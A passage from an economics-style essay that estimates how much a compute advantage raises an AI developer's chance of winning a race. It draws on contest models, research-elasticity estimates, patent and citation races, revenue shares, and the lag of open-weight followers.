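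If the larger developer takes 18 months, the last bracket is 1.83. For the smaller developer, x_0/x is 2, so we multiply 1.83 by 1.41 and add 1, which gives 3.59. That is 2^(22.1/12), so the smaller developer takes 22.1 months. If compute did not grow, the smaller developer would take 1.41 times as long as its rival, or 25.5 months. Growth in compute narrows the gap because the smaller developer does more of its work later, when it has more chips.

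These dates involve no luck, so the larger developer always arrives first. Luck affects only which developer then becomes the market leader. A developer's chance of winning the commercial prize is proportional to e^(−κT), where T is its arrival time in months and κ = 0.075. Each month's lead multiplies its odds against a rival by e^0.075, or about 1.08. The larger developer's lead of 4.1 months gives it odds of 1.36 to 1, which is the 58 percent chance mentioned earlier. Gan doesn't give the whole prize to the first developer to arrive because customers can switch to a later model.

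A lab that loses the prize can still be worth something. In the baseline, every lab that survives has some value of its own, and the prize is worth three times that value. With two developers on these terms, the larger one has 67 percent of the compute and a 100 percent chance of arriving first, but it can expect only about 55 percent of their combined value.

The figure of 58 percent depends on several guesses. Gan took the 18 months and the number of labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The elasticity, the growth of compute and the tenfold acceleration are assumptions. Gan fit κ to another assumption, the one mentioned earlier about how much compute racing labs put into research. That fit determines only the product of κ and the prize's share of the industry's total value, and Gan assumed that share to be half. If the prize were a quarter of the total, κ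 would be 0.15 and the larger developer would win the prize 65 percent of the time. If it were three quarters, κ would be 0.05 and the chance would be 55 percent.

The fitted value also depends on how dangerous the race is. Labs in the model risk a catastrophe to win the prize, so a greater danger requires a larger reward for speed to explain why they race. Gan's baseline has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25 percent instead, κ falls to about 0.01 and the larger developer's chance of winning the prize falls to 51 percent, even though nothing about customers or products has changed. The 58 percent therefore illustrates how a developer that is sure to lead can still lose the prize, but it is not an estimate of how much a lead helps.

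Labs also race harder when the prize depends more on speed. With everything else at the baseline, halving κ, which sets that dependence, cuts the share of compute that the three labs in Gan's model put into research from 50 percent to 8 percent. Doubling κ raises the share to 95 percent, the most the model allows. Two developers with equal compute could therefore move at very different speeds if they disagreed about how much customers reward arriving early.

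### Ratios and differences

Tullock's formula uses the ratio of the contestants' efforts, so the odds are the same whether the efforts are 2 and 1 or 200 and 100, while Gan's uses the difference between them. The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared the two forms in 1989. Both formulas in the table are calibrated to give the larger contestant a 67 percent chance when efforts are 2 and 1, and the table shows how the odds change at other effort levels.

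| Efforts | Ratio form | Difference form |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 3 and 2 | 60% | 67% |
| 4 and 2 | 67% | 80% |
| 20 and 10 | 67% | 99.9% |
| 2 and 0 | 100% | 80% |

A compute share is a ratio, so it can equal a chance of winning only in the ratio form. In the difference form, where the chance depends on differences in compute, a large enough proportional increase in everyone's compute would make the largest developer almost certain to win, even though no shares had changed. The difference form also describes a search poorly, because a developer with no compute would win a fifth of the time, as the last row shows. The difference form makes more sense for arrival dates, where zero has no special meaning.

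Because Gan applies the difference form to dates, the same compute shares can give different chances of winning. If both developers had twice as much compute, they would arrive after 14.4 and 18 months, and the larger one would have a 57 percent chance of winning. With ten times as much, they would arrive after 7.9 and 10.3 months, and its chance would be 55 percent, because a twofold advantage in compute gives a shorter lead when both developers move faster.

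### Profits without a finish line

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, there is never a moment when one firm wins and the other loses, because a firm that stops advancing its technology keeps earning from what it has built. The two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Each earns profits continuously, and these rise as its own technology advances and fall as its rival's does. More advanced technology brings a risk of disaster, which would end both firms' profits.

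In their leading example, firm 1 has technology x_1, firm 2 has technology x_2, and firm 1 gets a share

e^(γx_1) / (e^(γx_1) + e^(γx_2))

of a prize that grows with its own technology. The constant γ sets how strongly a lead affects the shares. With γ = 1 and the prize growing at a rate of 0.3, two values that appear in their illustrations, a firm that is one unit ahead earns 79 percent of the two firms' combined profits. It keeps earning that proportion for as long as it stays one unit ahead.

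In their second example, better technology lowers the cost of production, and a lead becomes less valuable as both firms advance. With the settings from one of their illustrations, a firm that has advanced one unit while its rival is still at the start earns 71 percent of the combined profits. If both then advance four more units, the leader is still one unit ahead but earns barely more than half, because both firms' costs are now close to zero.

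"Winning" here can only mean earning the larger share of profits, and that share depends on the market and on the date. The model has no formula to replace the proportional rule, because both firms move at the same speed and one gets ahead only by continuing after the other stops. But it supports Gan's finding about incentives. In the leading example, if each firm immediately sees when the other stops, raising γ from 0 to 1 increases the limit on how far they will go to 3.5 units, from 1.0.

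### What being first has earned

Scientists often describe research as a contest in which the first to publish gets all the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured the rewards for being first in structural biology, where teams work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Teams submit their results to a public archive, which usually keeps them hidden for two to six months until publication. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which two or more teams submitted the same structure before any of them knew about the others' results.

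The losing papers received 21 percent fewer citations than the winning ones, so the loser got 44 percent of the pair's total. If our two developers raced for citations divided this way, the larger one would finish first 67 percent of the time but would receive only about 52 percent of the citations on average.

Reputation also mattered. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65 percent of the citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received 46 percent, less than the laboratory it had beaten. A similar effect among AI developers would favour companies that already have many customers, regardless of their compute.

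The 822 scientists who answered a survey greatly overestimated the penalty for losing, predicting on average that the loser would get 59 percent fewer citations. Contestants can therefore race as if the winner took everything even when it does not. The comparison with AI has limits. Both teams in these races had already finished their work, so the figures leave out anyone who gave up earlier. A scientist can also cite both papers for free, while a customer has less reason to pay for two similar products.

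A patent should come closer to a winner-take-all prize, because it gives its owner a legal monopoly. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, counted two American applications as a race if they were filed at nearly the same time and the examiner rejected claims in the later one because the earlier one already covered them. By this measure, 10 to 11 percent of patents were in a race. The loser could usually drop the rejected claims and still get a narrower patent.

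Winners did 14 percent more related research afterwards than losers, and Thompson told MIT Sloan that losers were almost three times as likely to abandon the invention. But Thompson and Kuhn found no effect on a firm's overall profits, and they argue that this is to be expected. A large firm enters many races and wins about as many as it loses, so a single result hardly changes its total profits.

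These averages give little idea of what winning an exceptional race is worth, because a few prizes are far larger than the rest. For example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed for the telephone on 14 February 1876. Bell got the patent and built a hugely successful company on it.

### How AI revenue divides

AI revenue has not all gone to one company, and the lead has changed hands. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) compares the run rates of Anthropic and OpenAI, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about $9 billion of the pair's combined $30 billion, or 30 percent. By the end of July 2026, it reportedly had $65 billion of about $105 billion, or 62 percent. You and Bye also cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion, which would give Anthropic about a third.

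The two companies count their revenue differently, which exaggerates Anthropic's lead. When a customer pays $100 through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record all of it, while OpenAI records only its own share of some of these sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion by its own method and $70 billion by Anthropic's. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares about $70 billion for OpenAI with $81 billion for Anthropic in November, which gives OpenAI 46 percent of the combined total. Using OpenAI's own figure of $50 billion, its share would be 38 percent.

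OpenAI lost first place while its revenue run rate grew from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later. In a market growing this fast, the second-place company can earn more than the leader did a year earlier.

Business customers seem willing to switch developers. Ramp, which provides company credit cards and expense software, tracks what American firms pay for. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a 41 percent share in Ramp's data for May 2026 and OpenAI had 39 percent. It describes firms moving easily between developers as models and prices change. Kitson's *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (2026) reports that OpenAI was gaining again by August. Shares alone do not show how often firms switch, though, because new customers also change them and a firm can pay both developers.

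A new model doesn't always raise revenue at once. OpenAI released new flagship models on 17 November 2026, but its annualized revenue at the end of the month was about $50 billion, largely unchanged from two months before, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*. Two weeks is a short time to judge by, and a billing mistake had given most users a discount on the new models.

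The total prize is also uncertain. In *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, Ramp economist Kharazian (2026) expects cheaper models to threaten both leaders' revenue growth among businesses. And revenue is not the same as profit. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but the company returned to an operating loss.

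The figures are more consistent with a sequence of prizes, where second place also wins something, than with a single prize for the first to arrive. But the market is only a few years old and its leader has changed only once, so we cannot infer how often the lead will change in future.

### If one milestone decides everything

People who expect a decisive strategic lead can accept all this evidence about past prizes. They argue that some later capability, such as AI that improves itself without human researchers, would let whoever reached it first stay ahead for good. That would be a single fixed prize, even if many temporary ones came before it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) comments on the document Anthropic published before selling shares to the public. On his reading, Anthropic makes self-improving AI the core of its business plan and claims that without such AI it will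 lose to its rivals.

The early part of Gan's model gives this view some support. When the larger developer finishes after 18 months, the smaller one has covered 44 percent of the distance on Gan's scale of capability. It covers the rest in the next four months, because better AI speeds up its research. So near the end of the race, a developer that is a few months ahead has much more capable AI. By Gan's equations, the larger developer is then progressing about five times as fast as the smaller one.

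That four-month lead would be decisive only if the developer could use it to stop its rival from finishing, or to gain something the rival could not take back once it had equally capable AI. RAND's simulations of lasting dominance show how a lead might reinforce itself, but they assume that one side already has the lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites work by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum that challenges the assumption of a decisive advantage.

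This disagreement matters a great deal under that paper's payoffs, which are 1 for a safe winner and 1 − W for a safe loser. If the larger developer (or country) wins two thirds of the time and no catastrophe occurs, its expected payoff is 1 − W/3 and its rival's is 1 − 2W/3. With W = 1, these are 0.67 and 0.33, in proportion to compute. With W = 0.7, one of the values the paper examines, they are 0.77 and 0.53. With W = 0.1, it hardly matters who wins, because the expected payoffs are 0.97 and 0.93.

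If there were a decisive milestone, the first developer to reach it would win, but the proportional rule could still be wrong. Each developer's chance of getting there first would depend on how progress accumulates and how much extra compute speeds it up. In Gan's model, the developer with two thirds of the compute would win every time.

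## How much research speed more compute buys

Gan assumed a research elasticity, ε, of 0.5, and the larger developer's chance of winning depends heavily on this value. In the two-developer example with memoryless search, the larger developer wins 67 percent of the time if ε is 1 but only 54 percent if it is 0.25. No frontier developer has published an experiment in which it gave some researchers more compute than others, so every estimate of ε is indirect.

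### What spending on researchers and chips implies

Economists often infer how useful an input is from how much firms spend on it. To get the most research from a fixed budget, a developer should divide it between salaries and chips so that the last dollar spent on each buys the same amount of research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that each input's elasticity then equals its share of spending, provided that doubling every input doubles research effort. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounts for the other two thirds, its elasticity, ε, is about 0.67, and a developer with twice the compute and the same staff does research about 59 percent faster.

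*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a similar argument for research in general. Labour makes up about 70 percent of R&D spending, which leaves at most 30 percent for equipment and everything else. That split is a poor guide to AI developers, who need far more computing than a typical laboratory.

Spending shares reflect developers' beliefs about the value of chips, which could be wrong. The method also ignores duplication between parallel experiments. If doubling both staff and compute made research only 41 percent faster because of this duplication, ε would be about 0.33 instead of 0.67.

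A spending share also indicates the effect of only small changes in compute. The effect of a twofold advantage depends on how easily chips can replace researchers, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If σ is high, a developer can easily make up for a shortage of either with more of the other, while a σ of zero means research needs the two in fixed proportions.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted towards compute between 2014 and 2024, as it became much cheaper relative to researchers. Their 27 yearly observations gave a σ of 2.58, which means that compute replaces researchers easily. A second model, in which only experiments close to the scale of the latest models count, gave −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate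 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

We can convert these results into values of ε by again assuming that compute is two thirds of spending. With σ = 2.58, doubling compute while keeping staff fixed raises research effort by 64 percent, so ε is about 0.71. With σ = 1, the increase is 59 percent. But with σ = 0, a developer that already has chips and researchers in the right proportions gains nothing from more chips.

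The estimate of zero is weakly supported. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed much. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research.

In Tadepalli's model, described earlier, doubling the compute that runs AI researchers adds 36 or 11 percent to research output, which corresponds to an ε of 0.44 or 0.15. These values may be too low for compute as a whole, because the model leaves out the compute that experiments need.

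### What the pace of progress implies

Researchers have also compared progress with effort over time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests on a single scale to compare models that had never been run on the same test. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so each year a developer needs about a sixth as much training compute to reach the same capability. Cunningham and colleagues collected other estimates, which range from 1.5-fold a year for the first stage of training at small scale to tenfold for the whole process.

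Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, which gives a return of 1. If efficiency grew sixfold a year instead, the return would be 1.6, and if it grew tenfold, the return would be 2.1.

A return of 1 does not mean that ε is 1, even if compute is the only input. Suppose efficiency A grows at a percentage rate proportional to

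R^λ / A^β,

where R is research effort, λ says how much extra effort speeds up research now, and β says how quickly further improvements get harder. With steady growth, the ratio of the two growth rates equals λ/β. It is 1 if λ and β are both 1, and also if both are 0.4. Doubling effort makes research twice as fast in the first case and only 32 percent faster in the second. Historical growth rates are therefore compatible with almost any ε, unless we also know how quickly ideas get harder to find.

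We can use the yearly gain in efficiency to estimate how far ahead a smaller developer's methods must be to make up for having less training compute. At sixfold a year, efficiency doubles in 4.6 months, so a developer with methods 4.6 months ahead could train an equally good model with half the compute. It would need a lead of 7.6 months if efficiency improved threefold a year, or 3.6 months if it improved tenfold.

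A cruder estimate of ε comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's spending on compute has been quadrupling each year. If compute alone had caused the acceleration, ε would be 0.5, since 4^0.5 = 2.

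But Anthropic's staff has probably grown too, and its models have become more useful to researchers, so 0.5 may be too high. It could also be too low, because ideas may have become harder to find during the year. Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion in detail, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Why compute matters when algorithms drive progress

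Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, despite recent figures from the company that might suggest it matters little. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that better algorithms have dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. He adds that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

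These statements are compatible because the 10^26 operations are training compute, while finding better algorithms takes research compute. A developer can therefore need a lot of compute to discover a method for training models with little compute.

A rough calculation shows that a developer can have far more compute than one training run needs. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, a run of 10^26 operations takes 2.9 million chip-days. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Together, those chips could finish the run in about two and a half days, or complete about 150 such runs in a year. Anthropic releases far fewer models than that, so even after allowing for the chips that serve customers, much of its compute must go into work other than training the models it releases.

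The limit may not apply to Anthropic's largest models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to a forum post by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that "most" doesn't rule out some models having used more.

If Kaplan is right about the importance of compute, ε is not close to zero, but it is not necessarily high. Compute could have an elasticity of 0.4 and still be the most important input, as long as every other input had a lower elasticity.

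*My picture of the present in AI* includes the guess that AI tools make engineers in at least one leading company 1.6 times as fast, but make overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, partly because experiments also need compute. Those figures imply that the elasticity of progress with respect to engineering speed is 0.3 to 0.4. If all the elasticities add up to 1, compute and every other input together account for the remaining 0.6 to 0.7.

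### When one developer uses its compute better

The analysis so far assumes that a unit of compute is equally useful to both developers. In practice, one developer may choose better experiments and learn more from each. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill in AI models with eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning a model. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. The coding agent was the same in every attempt, and each attempt could use a single H100 for up to 40 hours.

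Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, many with experience at leading AI companies, to direct the same coding agent. At least two experts attempted each task, and the models were compared with the best attempt. If that expert needed 20 chip-hours to reach a score that a model reached in 10, the model counted as twice as efficient. On average, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

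If efficiency and compute multiply, a developer that is 2.3 times as efficient can match a rival with 2.3 times as much compute. The table shows how often the larger developer wins a memoryless race when the smaller one has half as much compute but uses it more efficiently.

| Smaller developer's relative efficiency | Larger developer wins, ε = 0.5 | Larger developer wins, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 67% |
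| 1.15 | 57% | 63% |
| 2.3 | 48% | 47% |
| 4.37 | 40% | 31% |

The advantage may be larger than this when ε is low. In TasteVal, a model that is 2.3 times as efficient reaches the same result in less time on the same chip. Extra chips save less time, because they allow more experiments at once but not more rounds of learning from the results. If ε is 0.5, a developer needs 5.3 times as many chips to work 2.3 times as fast. So if the smaller developer's whole research effort becomes 2.3 times as fast, the larger one wins only 38 percent of races.

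Both developers could use Opus 5.5, though, and then the efficiency gap between it and human experts would give neither an advantage over the other. One developer could gain an edge only through better researchers or a model it kept to itself. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the efficiency of the best models had doubled every three months since December 2025. On that trend, a developer whose research models were three months behind its rival's would be set back as much as if its compute were halved.

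Real research is also messier than these tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn designed so that anyone could check the results quickly. When they hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of two older Claude models fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They also found no newly invented components in the 540 of the models' final submissions that they examined. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving.

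One of their side experiments comes close to measuring an elasticity. They made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, which raised the total cost of a run by 53 percent and made the model 1.38 times as efficient with experimental compute. If cost is a fair measure of compute, the elasticity is about 0.76. But the 95 percent interval for the 1.38 figure runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

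### Whether returns rise with scale

If larger developers can make discoveries that smaller ones can't, ε could be above 1 over some range of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that some improvements in algorithms help much more at large scale. They trained small transformers, the design behind today's language models, and small LSTMs, an older design. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

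They then extrapolated to training runs of 1.3 × 10^22 operations and combined the result with estimates for other improvements. That was the 2023 level on a trend line for notable models, though the best models of that year used far more. At that scale, algorithms had become about 3,360 times as efficient as the LSTM, but in runs of 10^16 operations they were perhaps only 20 times as efficient. Two changes that matter more at larger scale accounted for 88 percent of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

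By their estimates, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by 63 percent a year, while the compute used to train notable models grows 4.1-fold. This implies that doubling compute increases the advantage by about 27 percent. If one developer has twice the other's compute and both switch from LSTMs to transformers, matching the larger developer's model with an LSTM would take about 2.5 times as much compute as matching the smaller one's. But the larger developer still has only twice as much compute for training transformers. A method of this kind therefore widens the larger developer's lead in model quality but does not directly make its research faster.

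Larger experiments can speed up research if the value of some good ideas isn't visible in small ones. In 2020, a team led by Jared Kaplan published a rule for dividing training compute between a bigger model and more data. The rule gave too little weight to data, partly because the team had tested it on small models. Within the range the team tested, a better rule published in 2022 makes little difference, but at 1.3 × 10^22 operations it is about 3.7 times as efficient. A developer that could run only small experiments would have had little chance of noticing the mistake, but it could still read about the correction, so publication removed much of the larger developers' advantage.

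The result is extrapolated a long way, from models with at most 29 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to budgets many thousands of times larger. It also conflicts with *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which analyzed past models statistically and found that gains of this kind were negligible. The experiments are probably better evidence on this point, because better algorithms and larger training runs arrived together in the past, so their effects are hard to separate in historical data. Gundlach and colleagues also found that most of the individual improvements they tested worked about equally well at every scale they tried, so a small developer could have found those just as well as a large one.

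There may also be a minimum amount of compute below which a developer can't compete. Suppose each developer must set aside m units for a fixed-size final training run, and its search speed is proportional to the rest. With m = 0.5, the larger developer has 1.5 units left and the smaller one has 0.5. Doubling total compute then triples search speed, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.6, and the larger developer wins 75 percent of the time. If m reaches 1, the smaller developer has nothing left for research and always loses.

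The minimum compute needed for a final run seems too low to matter much for the largest developers. If the final run took a tenth of the smaller developer's compute, the larger developer would win 68 percent of the time instead of 67. Final runs took roughly that share of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $170 million at $2.50 per chip-hour, the price Jaffe and Sherburn used. That would exclude most start-ups and universities, but SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates, could complete the run in under five days using all its chips.

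The minimum could become important if the next capability needed a far larger training run. A run of 10^28 operations would take OpenAI about five and a half months on all the chips it used at the end of 2025, and would take SpaceXAI more than 15 months. So ε might be below 1 among today's leaders and well above 1 for a developer struggling to get enough compute for its first competitive model.

### The range of plausible values

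The estimates below are for a developer that gets more compute without hiring more people. The values for substitution and for developers' own spending are both based on the assumption that compute makes up two thirds of research costs.

| Basis of the estimate | Implied ε | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers' spending (Cunningham and colleagues) | 0.67 | Ignores duplicated work |
| Spending on all kinds of R&D (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*) | At most 0.3 | Not specific to AI |
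| Replacing researchers with compute (Whitfill and Wu) | 0.71 | Few observations, rough data |
| The same, counting only near-frontier experiments | 0 | Assumes a constant number of experiments |
| Compute used only to run AI researchers (Tadepalli) | 0.15–0.44 | Leaves out experiments |
| Anthropic's acceleration (Scripps News) | 0.5 | Other causes changed too |
| Longer thinking by an AI researcher (Jaffe and Sherburn) | 0.76 | Could be zero |

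An ε of about 0.2 to 0.8 seems reasonable for developers well above any minimum scale. A value near zero is hard to reconcile with the billions of dollars developers spend on research compute, and a value above 0.8 would require very little duplication and few tasks that need more people. Gan's 0.5 is in the middle of the range, but the evidence doesn't favor it over other values in the range.

Over this range, the larger developer wins between 53 and 64 percent of memoryless races. For the proportional rule to hold, progress would have to accumulate enough to make up the difference, which requires an accumulation exponent k between 1.25 and 5. If the larger developer also had twice as many researchers, ε could be close to 1.

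The easiest way to narrow the range would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the compute, twice the researchers, or both, as Cunningham and colleagues propose. An estimate of 40 percent more progress from twice the compute would imply an ε of about 0.49. But managers could easily be wrong, and they might exaggerate the value of resources they want.

A developer could test this better by randomly giving its teams different amounts of compute and labour, an experiment also on Cunningham and colleagues' list. Each team would work towards the same measurable target, such as cutting the cost of training a given model by a fifth. If teams with twice the compute took 21 days instead of 30, ε would be about 0.5. Doubling both staff and compute for some teams would show how far a lack of people had kept research speed from doubling.

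Such an experiment would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents in place of human researchers. One could adapt TasteVal by giving the same model one chip on some runs and 16 on others. With 16 times the compute, research would be 1.7 times as fast if ε were 0.2, and 9.2 times as fast if it were 0.8. That difference should be visible even in results as noisy as TasteVal's, especially if every task were run with both amounts of compute. The experiment would probably overestimate ε for a whole company, because it would not account for teams duplicating each other's work.

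Anthropic has begun to report how it allocates its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. With several years of such figures from several developers, economists could repeat Whitfill and Wu's analysis without assuming that research compute is always a third of training compute.

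## Whether developers search independently

The win rates calculated from the research elasticity also assume that developers search independently, which may be false. Rivals may try the same ideas, which helps the larger developer. They may learn from each other's results, which usually helps the smaller one. They may also depend on the same suppliers, which mostly affects when the race ends rather than who wins.

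### Trying the same ideas

In the earlier search through a list, the larger developer wins 75 percent of the time if each developer uses its own random order, and every time if both use the same order. If each skips the ideas its rival has tried, the larger developer tests two of every three new ideas, so it wins 67 percent of the time. The proportional rule can therefore hold even though progress accumulates, but only if developers tell each other what failed, which they rarely do.

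Real developers' searches probably overlap in part. If the two developers in the memoryless race shared all their luck in half of their races and none in the other half, the larger one would win 83 percent of races.

A smaller developer that follows the same hunches as its larger rival is bound to lose, so it has a reason to try different ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that developers short of compute take more risks on unusual methods, while those with more compute may keep to proven methods because a failed large run costs them more. That would reduce the overlap between their searches and bring the larger developer's win rate back towards 67 percent.

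Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are the best-known case of several developers reaching the same advance. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. DeepSeek followed in January 2025 and Anthropic in February. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the advance within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

This is weak evidence that they were all trying the same ideas. If two developers work through the same ideas in the same order and one is twice as fast, a discovery that takes the leader a year would take its rival two, leaving a gap of a year, not four or five months. Copying explains a short gap better. Chance can also explain it, because in the memoryless race with independent developers, the second discovery comes within three months of the first 28 percent of the time.

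Developers have also stayed close together since then. Between 5 February and 16 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each released a model that scored between 155.1 and 156.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests, according to Epoch AI. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year, so the gap between the highest and lowest of these scores equals about six weeks of progress. OpenAI used about 1.75 times as much compute as Meta's lab at the end of 2025. If the research elasticity were 0.5 and the two developers learned nothing from each other, Meta would have been about six months behind OpenAI after two years of work from an equal start.

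Near-ties are common outside AI, as Hill and Stein found in structural biology and Thompson and Kuhn found for patents. But these studies identify teams that reached the same result, which doesn't show that the teams took the same approach. Two laboratories can work on the same protein with different methods and independent luck, so we can't infer from either study how much overlap to expect among AI developers.

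### Depending on the same suppliers

OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets its compute from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Apart from Google, the largest cloud companies have relied mostly on Nvidia chips. A shortage of those chips that slowed every developer equally would leave the win rates unchanged, just as a harder target would. Developers' progress would also slow at the same time, which an outsider could mistake for a sign that they were trying the same ideas.

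A shortage could hurt some developers more than others. Google designs most of its own AI chips, so trouble at Nvidia would probably hurt OpenAI more than DeepMind. If a shortage halved the larger developer's speed, its chance of winning would fall from 67 to 50 percent. If it halved the smaller developer's speed instead, the larger one's chance would rise to 80 percent. Someone who didn't know which developer would suffer should estimate the average, 65 percent, so this risk hardly changes a forecast.

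Tighter American export controls have already disrupted Chinese developers but not American ones. The controls interrupted Nvidia's official sales to China in 2025, and Huawei became the country's largest source of AI computing power.

A shared supplier can also spread knowledge. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that American firms help supply the data used to train Chinese models. If the same firms sell to American developers, developers in each country can benefit from what those in the other have learned to ask for.

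### How far behind the followers are

The clearest sign of learning between rivals is how soon followers match the leader. Most published estimates of this lag cover open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, or Chinese models, and many models are in both groups.

Researchers measure the lag in different ways. Epoch AI uses the ECI, while Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs a set of benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a separate result for cyber tasks.

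| Followers | Measure | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese, open-weight), 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo (American, open-weight), 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 177 days | Raschka |
| Open-weight, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
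| Open-weight, October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight | Public tests | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open-weight | Private tests | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Chinese, since 2023 | ECI | 7 months (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (Chinese, open-weight), April 2026 | CAISI's benchmarks | 8 months | CAISI |

The private tests suggest that followers tune their models to well-known benchmarks, so the shorter lags probably understate how far behind they are. The lag also depends on the definition of catching up. Epoch AI gets four months by counting an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model must have the higher estimated score, the lag is six months.

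A lag also grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer, Moonshot, published the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, so its research was closer to the frontier than the weights' release date implies. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi scored higher on another Artificial Analysis index than the closed model that the table treats as its equal.

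Chinese developers have stayed this close with very little compute. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. (This is about half the share in *The Epoch Brief*, cited at the beginning. It leaves out smuggled chips and foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent, which may explain some of the difference.)

A rough calculation shows how much learning this might imply. Suppose Chinese developers started level with American ones at the beginning of 2023, had a tenth of their research compute, and had a research elasticity, ε, of 0.5. Without spillovers they would work 32 percent as fast, and after three years they would be about two years behind. To be only seven months behind, they would have to work 81 percent as fast. The spillover formula then gives a value of about 0.66 for φ, the fraction of a rival's progress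 that a developer can use.

φ is 0.36 if ε is 0.2, and 0.74 if ε is 0.8. Explaining the lag without spillovers would require an ε of about 0.09, well below the plausible range. Hidden compute doesn't change the result much. If Chinese developers really had a fifth of the American total, φ would still be 0.56 at the middle value of ε.

So spillovers from American to Chinese developers are probably large, but these values of φ are rough estimates. Chinese researchers may simply get more out of each chip. American developers may also have better models that they haven't released, in which case the true lag is longer and φ is lower. The formula also treats each country as one developer that pools all its work.

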